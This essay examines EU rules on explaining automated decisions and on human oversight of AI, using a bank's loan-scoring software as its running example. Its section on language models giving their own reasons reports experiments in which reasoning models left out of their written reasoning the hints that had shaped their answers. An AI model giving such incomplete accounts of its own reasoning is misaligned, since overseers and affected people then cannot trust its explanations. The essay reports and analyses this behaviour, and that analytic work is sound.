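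In money terms, a contract for €10 a month is much closer to a shopping recommendation than to a parole decision, but the duty to explain was no weaker. Data protection law sets the threshold at a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and above it the Court did not make the explanation depend on the sum at stake.

### What the AI Act adds

The right in the Dun & Bradstreet case covers decisions that a machine makes alone. The applicant who was refused the €12,000 loan may not have this right, because a loan officer confirmed the refusal. However, the Court had held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

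Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for cases like hers. According to *Article 86*, the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law, such as the GDPR, already provides it.

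The bank could probably comply with Article 86 without explaining how the software works internally. It would have to say that the software produced a score, that an officer confirmed the result and that debt and missed payments were the main grounds. This is closer to what the expert group means by openness about how an organisation uses a system than to a technical explanation of the output. It may be enough for somebody who wants to object.

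Article 13 concerns an earlier stage, what the developer tells the deployer. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and they must come with instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what these contain, including:

- the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and known circumstances that may reduce it
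- risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs

The instructions must also describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose model lacks this ability has nothing to describe. The developer must still make the output interpretable, but this is a looser standard, which a score with a short guide to its meaning might meet. The bank could therefore have to give its customers explanations that its supplier never had to make possible, and it would be wise to settle the matter in the purchase contract.

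People also need to understand the instructions they are given. The amending law of July 2026 relaxed the rule on this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and need only support the development of that knowledge.

It is uncertain when Article 86 takes effect for the loan applicant. According to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the amending law postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 13, to December 2027 for listed uses. The law did not change the starting date of Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a literal reading people have had this right since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that there is legally no high-risk system to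 explain until those rules apply. The Commission's final guidelines on classification are not due until August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Article 86 also leaves unclear how detailed an explanation must be. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European umbrella group of consumer organisations, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should settle this, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and in both the explanation exists so that people can use their other rights. BEUC concludes that the explanation should help consumers notice breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data or a lack of effective human supervision, so that they can complain to the authorities. It also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse one.

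The first step of this argument is persuasive, since a right to complain is of little use to people who don't know what went wrong. The conclusion about breaches is harder to draw from the text, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank is also unlikely to admit in a letter to a customer that its supervision was ineffective. Regulators with access to the logs seem better able to find that out.

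### Whether explanations help people notice errors

The law assumes that people who receive an explanation can use it. Experiments have mostly tested this assumption on people who make decisions with an AI system's help, as the loan officer does. A good explanation should make them accept correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. If they accept both more often, the explanation has merely persuaded them.

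*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also got explanations in ordinary language, and their decisions were more accurate. The explanations worked by making people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, people could improve their results simply by following it more often.

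The experiment also varied whether participants saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. Seeing them made people follow the combined advice more when the two assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. It had no effect on what people did when the assessments disagreed.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations from large language models on people who could not check the answers. They showed each participant, all high school graduates, eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of five groups of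 25 people saw something different besides the answer. In the table below, the share of wrong answers rejected is calculated from the other two figures, using the even split between right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw besides the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
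| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures are somewhat more favorable than that. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. But the full reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers, and a one-sided argument seems to have made them slightly worse at it. Arguments on both sides helped people reject wrong answers the most, though with groups this small the six-point gain could be chance.

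Experience with AI may change how people respond to its explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looks at cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the system's. When the system's answer was right and came with a written explanation, 76.7% of people who had not used AI before switched to it, compared with 51.1% of those who had. People who had used AI also switched to a wrong answer 36.9% of the time.

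Explanations may fail by drawing attention away from the recommendation they explain. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants judged shift plans recommended by an AI system. They welcomed the explanations, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice, but acceptance rates and confidence did not change significantly. Participants did spend more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers infer that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan, though gaze is an imperfect measure of checking. A loan officer who reads the software's reasons instead of the applicant's file would be making the same mistake.

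Explanations can fail to protect even professionals from a biased AI system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop reflects the combined effect of the biased system and its explanations, so it does not show that the explanations made matters worse.

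These results give little reason to expect that explanations will turn a loan officer into an effective check on the software. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing to it. The results are much weaker evidence about the applicant, because the participants judged used cars, exam questions, shift plans and patients, whereas she would be reading about herself. She knows things the software may not, such as whether she missed those two payments.

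### When a language model gives its own reasons

Language models can write a fluent explanation for anything, so a bank might be tempted to have one both assess the application and write the refusal letter. Before answering, many current models generate a reasoning trace, a long passage of intermediate text that looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

A model's written reasoning may not accurately explain how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model had evidently used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for their successors may be quite different, but the experiment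 shows that a model can give a seemingly complete account that omits what determined its answer.

Users often do not see the model's reasoning traces themselves. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of the traces. Some explanations come from a separate request after the model has already answered. Palod and colleagues also cite research in which answers could be correct even when the traces were not meaningful, and a study in which users who saw an unfaithful explanation by itself trusted it as much as a genuine one. Users therefore cannot be expected to notice when an explanation is unfaithful.

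This is also a legal problem, because the Court of Justice requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied. A bank that copies a model's stated reasons into a letter does not know whether they meet that standard. It would do better to run the same application again with €5,000 of debt instead of €9,000 and see whether the decision changes. It would have to repeat the test several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The test would give the bank a counterfactual explanation that does not depend on the model's stated reasons.

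### Whether explainable systems are less accurate

Banks could avoid much of this difficulty by using models simple enough to understand. The usual objection is that they would lose accuracy, and the expert group accepts that there may be a trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

How much accuracy is lost by using a model that a person can follow step by step depends on the kind of data. For photographs, speech and free text, no such model comes close to the best neural networks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that complex models often have no significant advantage on tables of meaningful facts, such as income, debts and missed payments.

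The example of parole, which the expert group itself uses to illustrate a high need for explanation, supports her argument. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses up to 137 facts about a defendant, but a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was just as accurate. Both were right in about two cases out of three. A prisoner could check the simple formula by hand and argue about whether it is fair.

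More information does not always make even complex systems more accurate. Mishra and colleagues note that networks trained on several kinds of input often rely on whichever is easiest to learn from, and can do worse than a network trained on the best single input.

The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore likely to be small in credit scoring and parole, where the data are mostly tables. The people affected by these decisions also have a strong claim to reasons. The pilot checklist includes a question about whether the organisation tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the application. A bank that chose a black box without comparing it with a simpler model cannot say how much accuracy it would have given up for a model it could explain.

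## Human in the loop, on the loop and in command

The expert group's 2019 guidelines define each of their three forms of oversight as a capability, so the definitions cover what a person is able to do but not how often or how well they do it.

Suppose again that the software gives an applicant 571 points and the cut-off is 600.

| Mode | The group's definition | What it allows at the bank |
|---|---|---|
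| Human in the loop | A human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system | A loan officer can look at each application before the bank replies, and can grant the loan despite the 571 points |
| Human on the loop | A human can intervene during design and monitors the system as it runs | A credit analyst helps to choose the data and set the cut-off, then watches the daily share of refusals |
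| Human in command | A human oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when, how and whether to use it | The head of lending can limit the software to small loans, let officers overrule it, or stop using it |

A bank can have all three at once, with different people in each position.

The group adds that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It gives no examples, but nobody could approve each squirt of fuel in a car engine. Lending is slow enough for people to review every decision, but doing so is expensive. If a bank receives 1,000 applications a day and an officer needs six minutes for each, the bank needs about 13 officers who do nothing else.

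Even a bank that can afford 13 officers to oversee its software may not want them to intervene in every decision. An officer who can change any result can also favour a friend or mark down an applicant with a foreign surname. Software can discriminate too, but the bank can test it on thousands of past applications, which is harder to do with the officers.

### What "on the loop" includes

Engineers usually say that a person is on the loop if she watches a running system and can step in. The group's definition also includes intervention at the design stage, before there are any applicants, but for the running system it mentions only monitoring. Under a literal reading, an analyst could be on the loop while she watches the software refuse every self-employed applicant, even if she can't stop it. The group probably didn't intend this, since it mentions the power to override a decision under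 human in command. But a bank that copied the definition into its procedures might appoint someone to monitor the software and forget to give her a way to stop it.

A good reason to count design as oversight is that moving the cut-off from 600 to 580 may change more results than an officer does in a year. But the people who made such choices may never see the system in use, so it seems odd to say they supervise it.

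Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, include part of the design stage in "on the loop" oversight. They use the term only for a system in operation, and distinguish three kinds by timing. Oversight is synchronous if an analyst can hold back a refusal before the letter goes out. It is asynchronous if she reads the week's refusals on Friday and adjusts the cut-off, which helps next week's applicants but not this week's. It is anticipatory if she sets limits in advance, for example that the software may never refuse anyone over a single missed payment. Baum and Laux count this last kind only if she can see how the limits work in practice and revise them, since a choice that nobody can revisit is ordinary design.

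### Why command includes the decision not to use a system

The group wants whoever is in command to consider a system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, some of which are not visible in any single decision. Suppose a factory closes and the software correctly predicts that people in the town are now more likely to default. Each refusal may be defensible, but together the refusals cut off credit to the town when it most needs it. An officer who reviews the applications one by one finds no mistake to correct, and the analyst finds that the software works as designed. Only someone who can restrict or abandon the software can address the overall effect.

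The group also says that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if its builders cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting requirements. This rule would have little effect unless someone had the authority to reject the system.

That authority can become unusable in practice over time. Once a bank has closed its branches and dismissed its loan officers, the head of lending may still be entitled to switch the software off, but nobody is left to process the applications. Keeping a human in command therefore costs money even in years when the human never uses that authority.

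### Control and oversight

The group uses "oversight" for all of these arrangements. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that regulators and companies often use the word without distinguishing oversight from control. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, whether set up beforehand or applied while the system runs. Oversight mostly means finding failures and correcting them afterwards, or supervising at the level of policy and management. They borrow the distinction partly from research on company boards, whose members monitor executives without doing the executives' work.

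At the bank, control includes a programmed rule that stops the software from lending more than €20,000 and an officer's power to hold back a refusal. Oversight includes a monthly audit of refusals and an appeal in which a person looks at the case again.

Oversight can prevent harm only if it comes with some form of control. An analyst who notices a sudden rise in loan refusals but cannot halt the software cannot prevent the harm. Without that control, much depends on whether the bank can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fraudulent payments, which banks can sometimes discover in time to reverse. A wrong refusal is harder to reverse. The bank can grant the loan a month later, but by then the applicant may have lost the job she needed a car for.

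Whether a person exercises control or oversight also depends on what one counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector. One can see the inspector as overseeing a machine or as the human in the loop of a single system. Similarly, a loan officer oversees the scoring software but is also part of the bank's lending process. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, provided that it states clearly how supervision works. If the officer counts as part of the process, someone else has to check the process, including her role in it.

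### Taking part in a decision or correcting it

Baum and Laux distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" by what would happen without the human. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result unless she contributes. She is on the loop if the process produces results by default and she can prevent or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

Suppose one bank sends no refusal until an officer signs it, while another sends every refusal at five o'clock unless an officer stops it. Baum and Laux argue that these arrangements differ in kind, although an older scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) places them on neighbouring levels. If the officer is ill, the first bank sends no refusals and the second sends all of them.

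This definition differs from the expert group's. The officer at the bank with the deadline can intervene in every decision, so she is in the loop by the group's definition but on the loop by Baum and Laux's. Two banks could therefore both report "a human in the loop" and mean arrangements that fail in opposite ways.

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight always means correcting a process from outside. In their account, an overseer is someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. An overseer who watches attentively and rightly does not intervene is still doing her job, because she would have stopped a bad result. But supplying a signature that the process requires does not make an officer an overseer.

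Baum and Laux treat taking part in a decision and overseeing it as separate roles, though they accept that one person can do both. A senior banker who must countersign every large loan, for example, seems to do both at the same time. The roles can get in each other's way, since she would be checking a process that she helps to run. Baum and Laux suggest giving somebody at another level of the organisation an independent view of the whole process, or showing the banker where her judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

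### Meaningful human control

Terms such as "human in the loop" have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons, where they bear on whether an attack is lawful. Campaigners found that asking for a human in the loop was not enough, because a soldier who fires whenever a computer signals is also in the loop. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began to call instead for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

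*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) sets out what such control might involve. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon also needs proper design and testing, and its operators need training. Much of this happens long before the weapon is used. Manheim and Homewood likewise point out that a human in the loop does not prevent the mistaken use of an autonomous weapon.

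The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea beyond weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) and set two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, is that it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

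A bank's loan software might satisfy the tracking condition if it refuses people because they are unlikely to repay, and that is the bank's own reason for refusing loans. It would not if it refused them because of a postcode that correlates with ethnic origin. The tracing condition fails if nobody at the bank or the software company understands what the model can do.

On this account, a bank could have meaningful control over software that decides every application without a human. Having an officer at every desk would not guarantee such control. This notion is much broader than Manheim and Homewood's because it concerns who can answer for an outcome as well as who could have stopped it. Meaningful control may still not satisfy an applicant who wants a person to consider her case.

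### The right not to face a purely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects this applicant more directly. The expert group refers to it under human agency, which concerns people's own freedom of choice, rather than under human oversight. Article 22 gives a right to the affected person, whereas oversight is a task an organisation gives to its staff.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice (CJEU) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The right is in principle a prohibition, so the bank breaks the law even if the applicant never invokes the right.

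A decision may be fully automated only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Human involvement therefore occurs at two different points. If an officer genuinely takes part in the decision, the bank avoids the prohibition. If the bank relies on an exception, a person becomes involved afterwards, at the applicant's request, to correct the automated decision.

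Baum and Laux think the wording of the prohibition invites organisations to add a human for form's sake, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "effectively overseen". In their view, a well-prepared overseer on the loop may therefore protect people better than an officer who signs everything. This is convincing if protection means fewer wrong decisions. An analyst who discovers a faulty model can spare thousands of applicants a wrong refusal, but does so without considering any applicant's own case.

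The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, has been more cautious. In April its presidency circulated *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note with a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions.

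The compromise would nevertheless widen the exception for contracts. At present, a loan applicant can argue that an automated refusal was unnecessary because a loan officer could have decided. Under the 21 May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), this argument would fail, because the bank could automate the decision even if a human could make it. The bank would only have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The applicant could still obtain human intervention afterwards, but the bank would have less reason to involve a person before the decision.

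None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole reform on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own before talks could begin, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

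If SCHUFA had been right, the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind an automated decision, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained the logic, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The decision also had to affect the woman significantly, and on this point the Court relied on the German judges' finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender draws so strongly on a score, whoever produces it makes an automated decision, and needs one of the three exceptions to do so lawfully.

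Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this factual finding turns the score into a decision. The same score could therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information when the bank often does not. The Court gave no percentage for how often a bank must follow the score.

A percentage would also be hard to interpret. Officers may follow 98% of low scores because they never look at anything else, or because they examine every application and the scores are good. Their decisions would be more revealing when a low-scoring application contains something the software could not take into account. If officers refuse these applicants as readily as the others, the score has determined the outcome.

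It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that runs the scoring software itself. The Court stressed the risk of a gap in protection when three parties are involved, and an applicant dealing only with the bank at least knows whom to ask. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on a third party. The applicant with 571 points could reasonably argue that the refusal was automated and that the officer's confirmation was a formality.

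### The clerk who approves every recommendation

Suppose the bank replaces its loan officers with a clerk. The software recommends granting or refusing each loan, and the bank sends its letter only after the clerk clicks "approve". After a year she has approved all 15,000 recommendations. Whether she is in the loop depends on the definition used and on what else she could have done.

If "approve" is the only button on her screen, she is not in the loop by the expert group's definition, because she cannot intervene. She is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because no letter goes out until she clicks. The group's definition seems better here, as it at least rules out a human who has no choice.

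If she also has a "reject" button but only twenty seconds for each application, she can still formally intervene in every decision. Baum and Laux would again place her in the loop, and the group's definition would probably include her too, unless "capability" requires enough time to review the application. Neither Baum and Laux nor Manheim and Homewood would consider her supervision effective. Manheim and Homewood write that a human who approves predetermined decisions gives an essentially automated process a "veneer of human oversight".

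She might also have read every application carefully and agreed each time, so her record alone does not prove that she is a rubber stamp. But 15,000 agreements in a row would be surprising even with very good software. Even careful reading would not guarantee an independent check. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that she now assesses patients' risks as the system does. Similarly, a clerk who learned the job from the software's recommendations may read an application closely and still notice only what the software would have detected.

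It seems better to count the clerk with two buttons as a human in the loop, even though we can infer very little from her presence about the quality of supervision. Reserving the term for clerks who exercise real judgment would fit what most people hope it means, but it would make the term hard to apply, because nobody could tell from the design of a process whether it had a human in the loop. A regulator who hears that a bank has a human in the loop should then ask how much time that person has, what she can see and when she last disagreed.

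Employing a clerk may not help the bank legally either. If low scores almost always lead to refusal, the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the software makes the decision, even if the clerk formally issues it. The bank would then need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, as it would without a clerk.

She can do little about this. The group leaves whoever is in command to decide how much discretion people have while using a system. At this bank, that is the head of lending, who decided that twenty seconds was enough.

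## What an overseer needs in order to make a difference

Suppose the head of lending now gives the clerk five minutes for each application instead of twenty seconds. She can read the file, but applicants benefit only if she turns wrong decisions into right ones. The case for oversight as a way of preventing errors has four premises:

1. The overseer notices when the system has made a mistake.
2. She judges those cases better than the system did.
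3. She has the power to change the result.
4. She uses that power.

If any of these steps fails, the mistake reaches the applicant, so an overseer who is fairly good at each step may still correct only a moderate share of mistakes. If she notices 80% of the mistakes, finds the right answer to 90% of those, has time to act on 95% of the ones she has solved, and acts on 88% of those she has time for, she corrects about 60% of all mistakes.

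*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out similar conditions. An overseer needs causal power, which is a real ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. She needs epistemic access, which means understanding enough to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. She also needs self-control, which a bored or exhausted person may lack, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks.

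A more practical framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works only if signs of trouble are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention works only if she is able and willing to act and a suitable action is feasible at that moment.

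The AI Act divides responsibility for equipping overseers between the developer and the deployer. Article 14(4) requires the developer to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

| Premise | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Pilot checklist in the 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
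|---|---|---|---|---|
| She notices mistakes | Epistemic access; self-control | Signs of trouble are available and she detects them | How does the organisation detect that something could go wrong? | 14(4)(a): understand the system's limits and monitor it; (b): stay aware of automation bias |
| She judges better | Epistemic access, including knowledge of the field | She interprets the signs correctly | No direct question | 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly; 26(2): competence and training |
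| She has the power | Causal power | She has authority, and intervention is feasible | Who is in control, and at what moments and with what tools can they intervene? Is there a stop button or procedure? | 14(4)(d): disregard or reverse the output; (e): stop the system; 26(2): authority |
| She uses it | Self-control; fitting intentions | She is willing to act | No direct question | 26(2): support, at most |

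The checklist and the Act are most specific about the overseer's power. Neither addresses whether the overseer judges better than the system. The Act requires competence, but a competent loan officer may still be worse at predicting defaults than the software she supervises. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the Act barely covers an overseer's intentions, since it regulates what people do. They add that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. An officer who doesn't know that the software used last year's income may interpret the score correctly and still miss the error.

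### Whether people notice errors

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the classic experiments on automation bias. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, and some had an automated aid that prompted them to respond. They knew that the gauges were reliable and that the aid could fail. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

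Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced group misclassified more than half of the X-rays that came with a wrong suggestion.

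*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging evidence from a child welfare hotline in the United States. Staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. They followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. The radiologists had the X-ray, but they received the suggestion at the same time.

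Timing may explain part of this difference. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own judgment tend to lean towards that answer, because they look selectively for evidence that supports it. Sterz and colleagues mention two remedies: making people think about a case for a while before they decide, and withholding the output until they have reached a view. Both take time, and people like systems less when they have to use them this way.

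Mistakes also become harder to notice as systems improve. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, an overseer who focuses on other things is acting sensibly on most days, and when nothing bad happens, she learns to be careless. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods.

Article 14(4)(b) addresses this by requiring that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone seems a weak remedy, since the students in the flight task knew the aid was fallible and still followed it. Practice may not be enough either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

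### Whether the overseer judges better than the system

An overseer who spots a suspicious decision still has to know what the right one would be. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as a loan officer does.

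The meta-analysis expresses differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The average hides a sharp split:

- Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- Where the AI alone was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54.

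In one set of experiments, combining people with an AI gave less accurate results than the AI alone on one task and more accurate results on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

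These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure is much less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results report how the AI performed alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

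In medicine, AI systems may already be much more accurate than the physicians who would oversee them. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports on a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question one another's conclusions. The system and the physicians worked through the same simulated cases step by step, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

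Suppose one of these physicians had to oversee the system on 100 of the difficult cases, and her mistakes were unrelated to the system's. The system would be wrong in about 17 cases, and she would know the right answer in about 6 of them. But she would also misdiagnose about 53 cases that the system had got right. Overruling it whenever she disagreed would do far more harm than good, so she would need some way of recognising the 6 cases in which she was right and the system was wrong.

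The physician can still be useful. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* notes that the study used simulations and doesn't establish that the system would do better with patients in everyday practice. A physician at the bedside may see that the patient is confused about when the pain began, or that somebody has swapped two blood samples. She can then correct the system because she has information it lacks, even if she is the worse diagnostician. A loan officer can do the same if he knows that an applicant starts a better-paid job next month.

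The case for an overseer depends less and less on her general skill and more on what she can find out for herself. If she sees only what the software saw, and the software is better at the task, there is little reason to expect her corrections to be right. The meta-analyses measure average performance, which is much less relevant when a person's only job is to stop a factory robot before it hits somebody, because she doesn't need to be better than the robot at assembling parts.

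### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose the bank's software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also overturns 2% of the correct ones. For now, every error counts the same.

| | Software makes 50 errors | Software makes 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors she misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct decisions she overturns | 19 | about 20 |
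| Errors left after review | 39 | about 24 |

With the weaker software, the reviewer reduces the errors from 50 to 39. After the developer improves the software, she works just as well as before but raises the errors from 10 to about 24, because she has fewer mistakes to find and still wrongly changes about as many correct decisions.

Let *p* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. She reduces errors only if *cp* is greater than *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* must be greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*). With her figures, this threshold is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. If the software makes fewer than about 32 errors in 1,000 decisions, the bank would make fewer mistakes without her.

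The 2024 meta-analysis compares people working with an AI to the AI alone, not to what people achieved with a weaker AI. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from it that better software makes things worse. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw roughly that conclusion in *Humanwashing*, writing that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. In the example, the improved software reduces errors from 39 to 24 even if the reviewer stays, so applicants are better off, though they would do better still if she left.

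One important assumption in the example is that her habits stay the same. She may well become more trusting as the software improves, in which case she will miss more errors but also overturn fewer correct decisions. If she still caught 60% of errors but wrongly overturned only 0.5% of correct decisions, the total would fall only from 10 errors to about 9, which would hardly justify her salary.

The other assumption is that all errors are equally bad, but in cancer screening, missing a tumour is far worse than recalling a healthy patient for another test. With the improved software, the reviewer corrects 6 errors and causes about 20, so her work is worthwhile if each error she corrects is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as each one she causes. An organisation that keeps a reviewer for this reason should be able to say which errors it considers more harmful.

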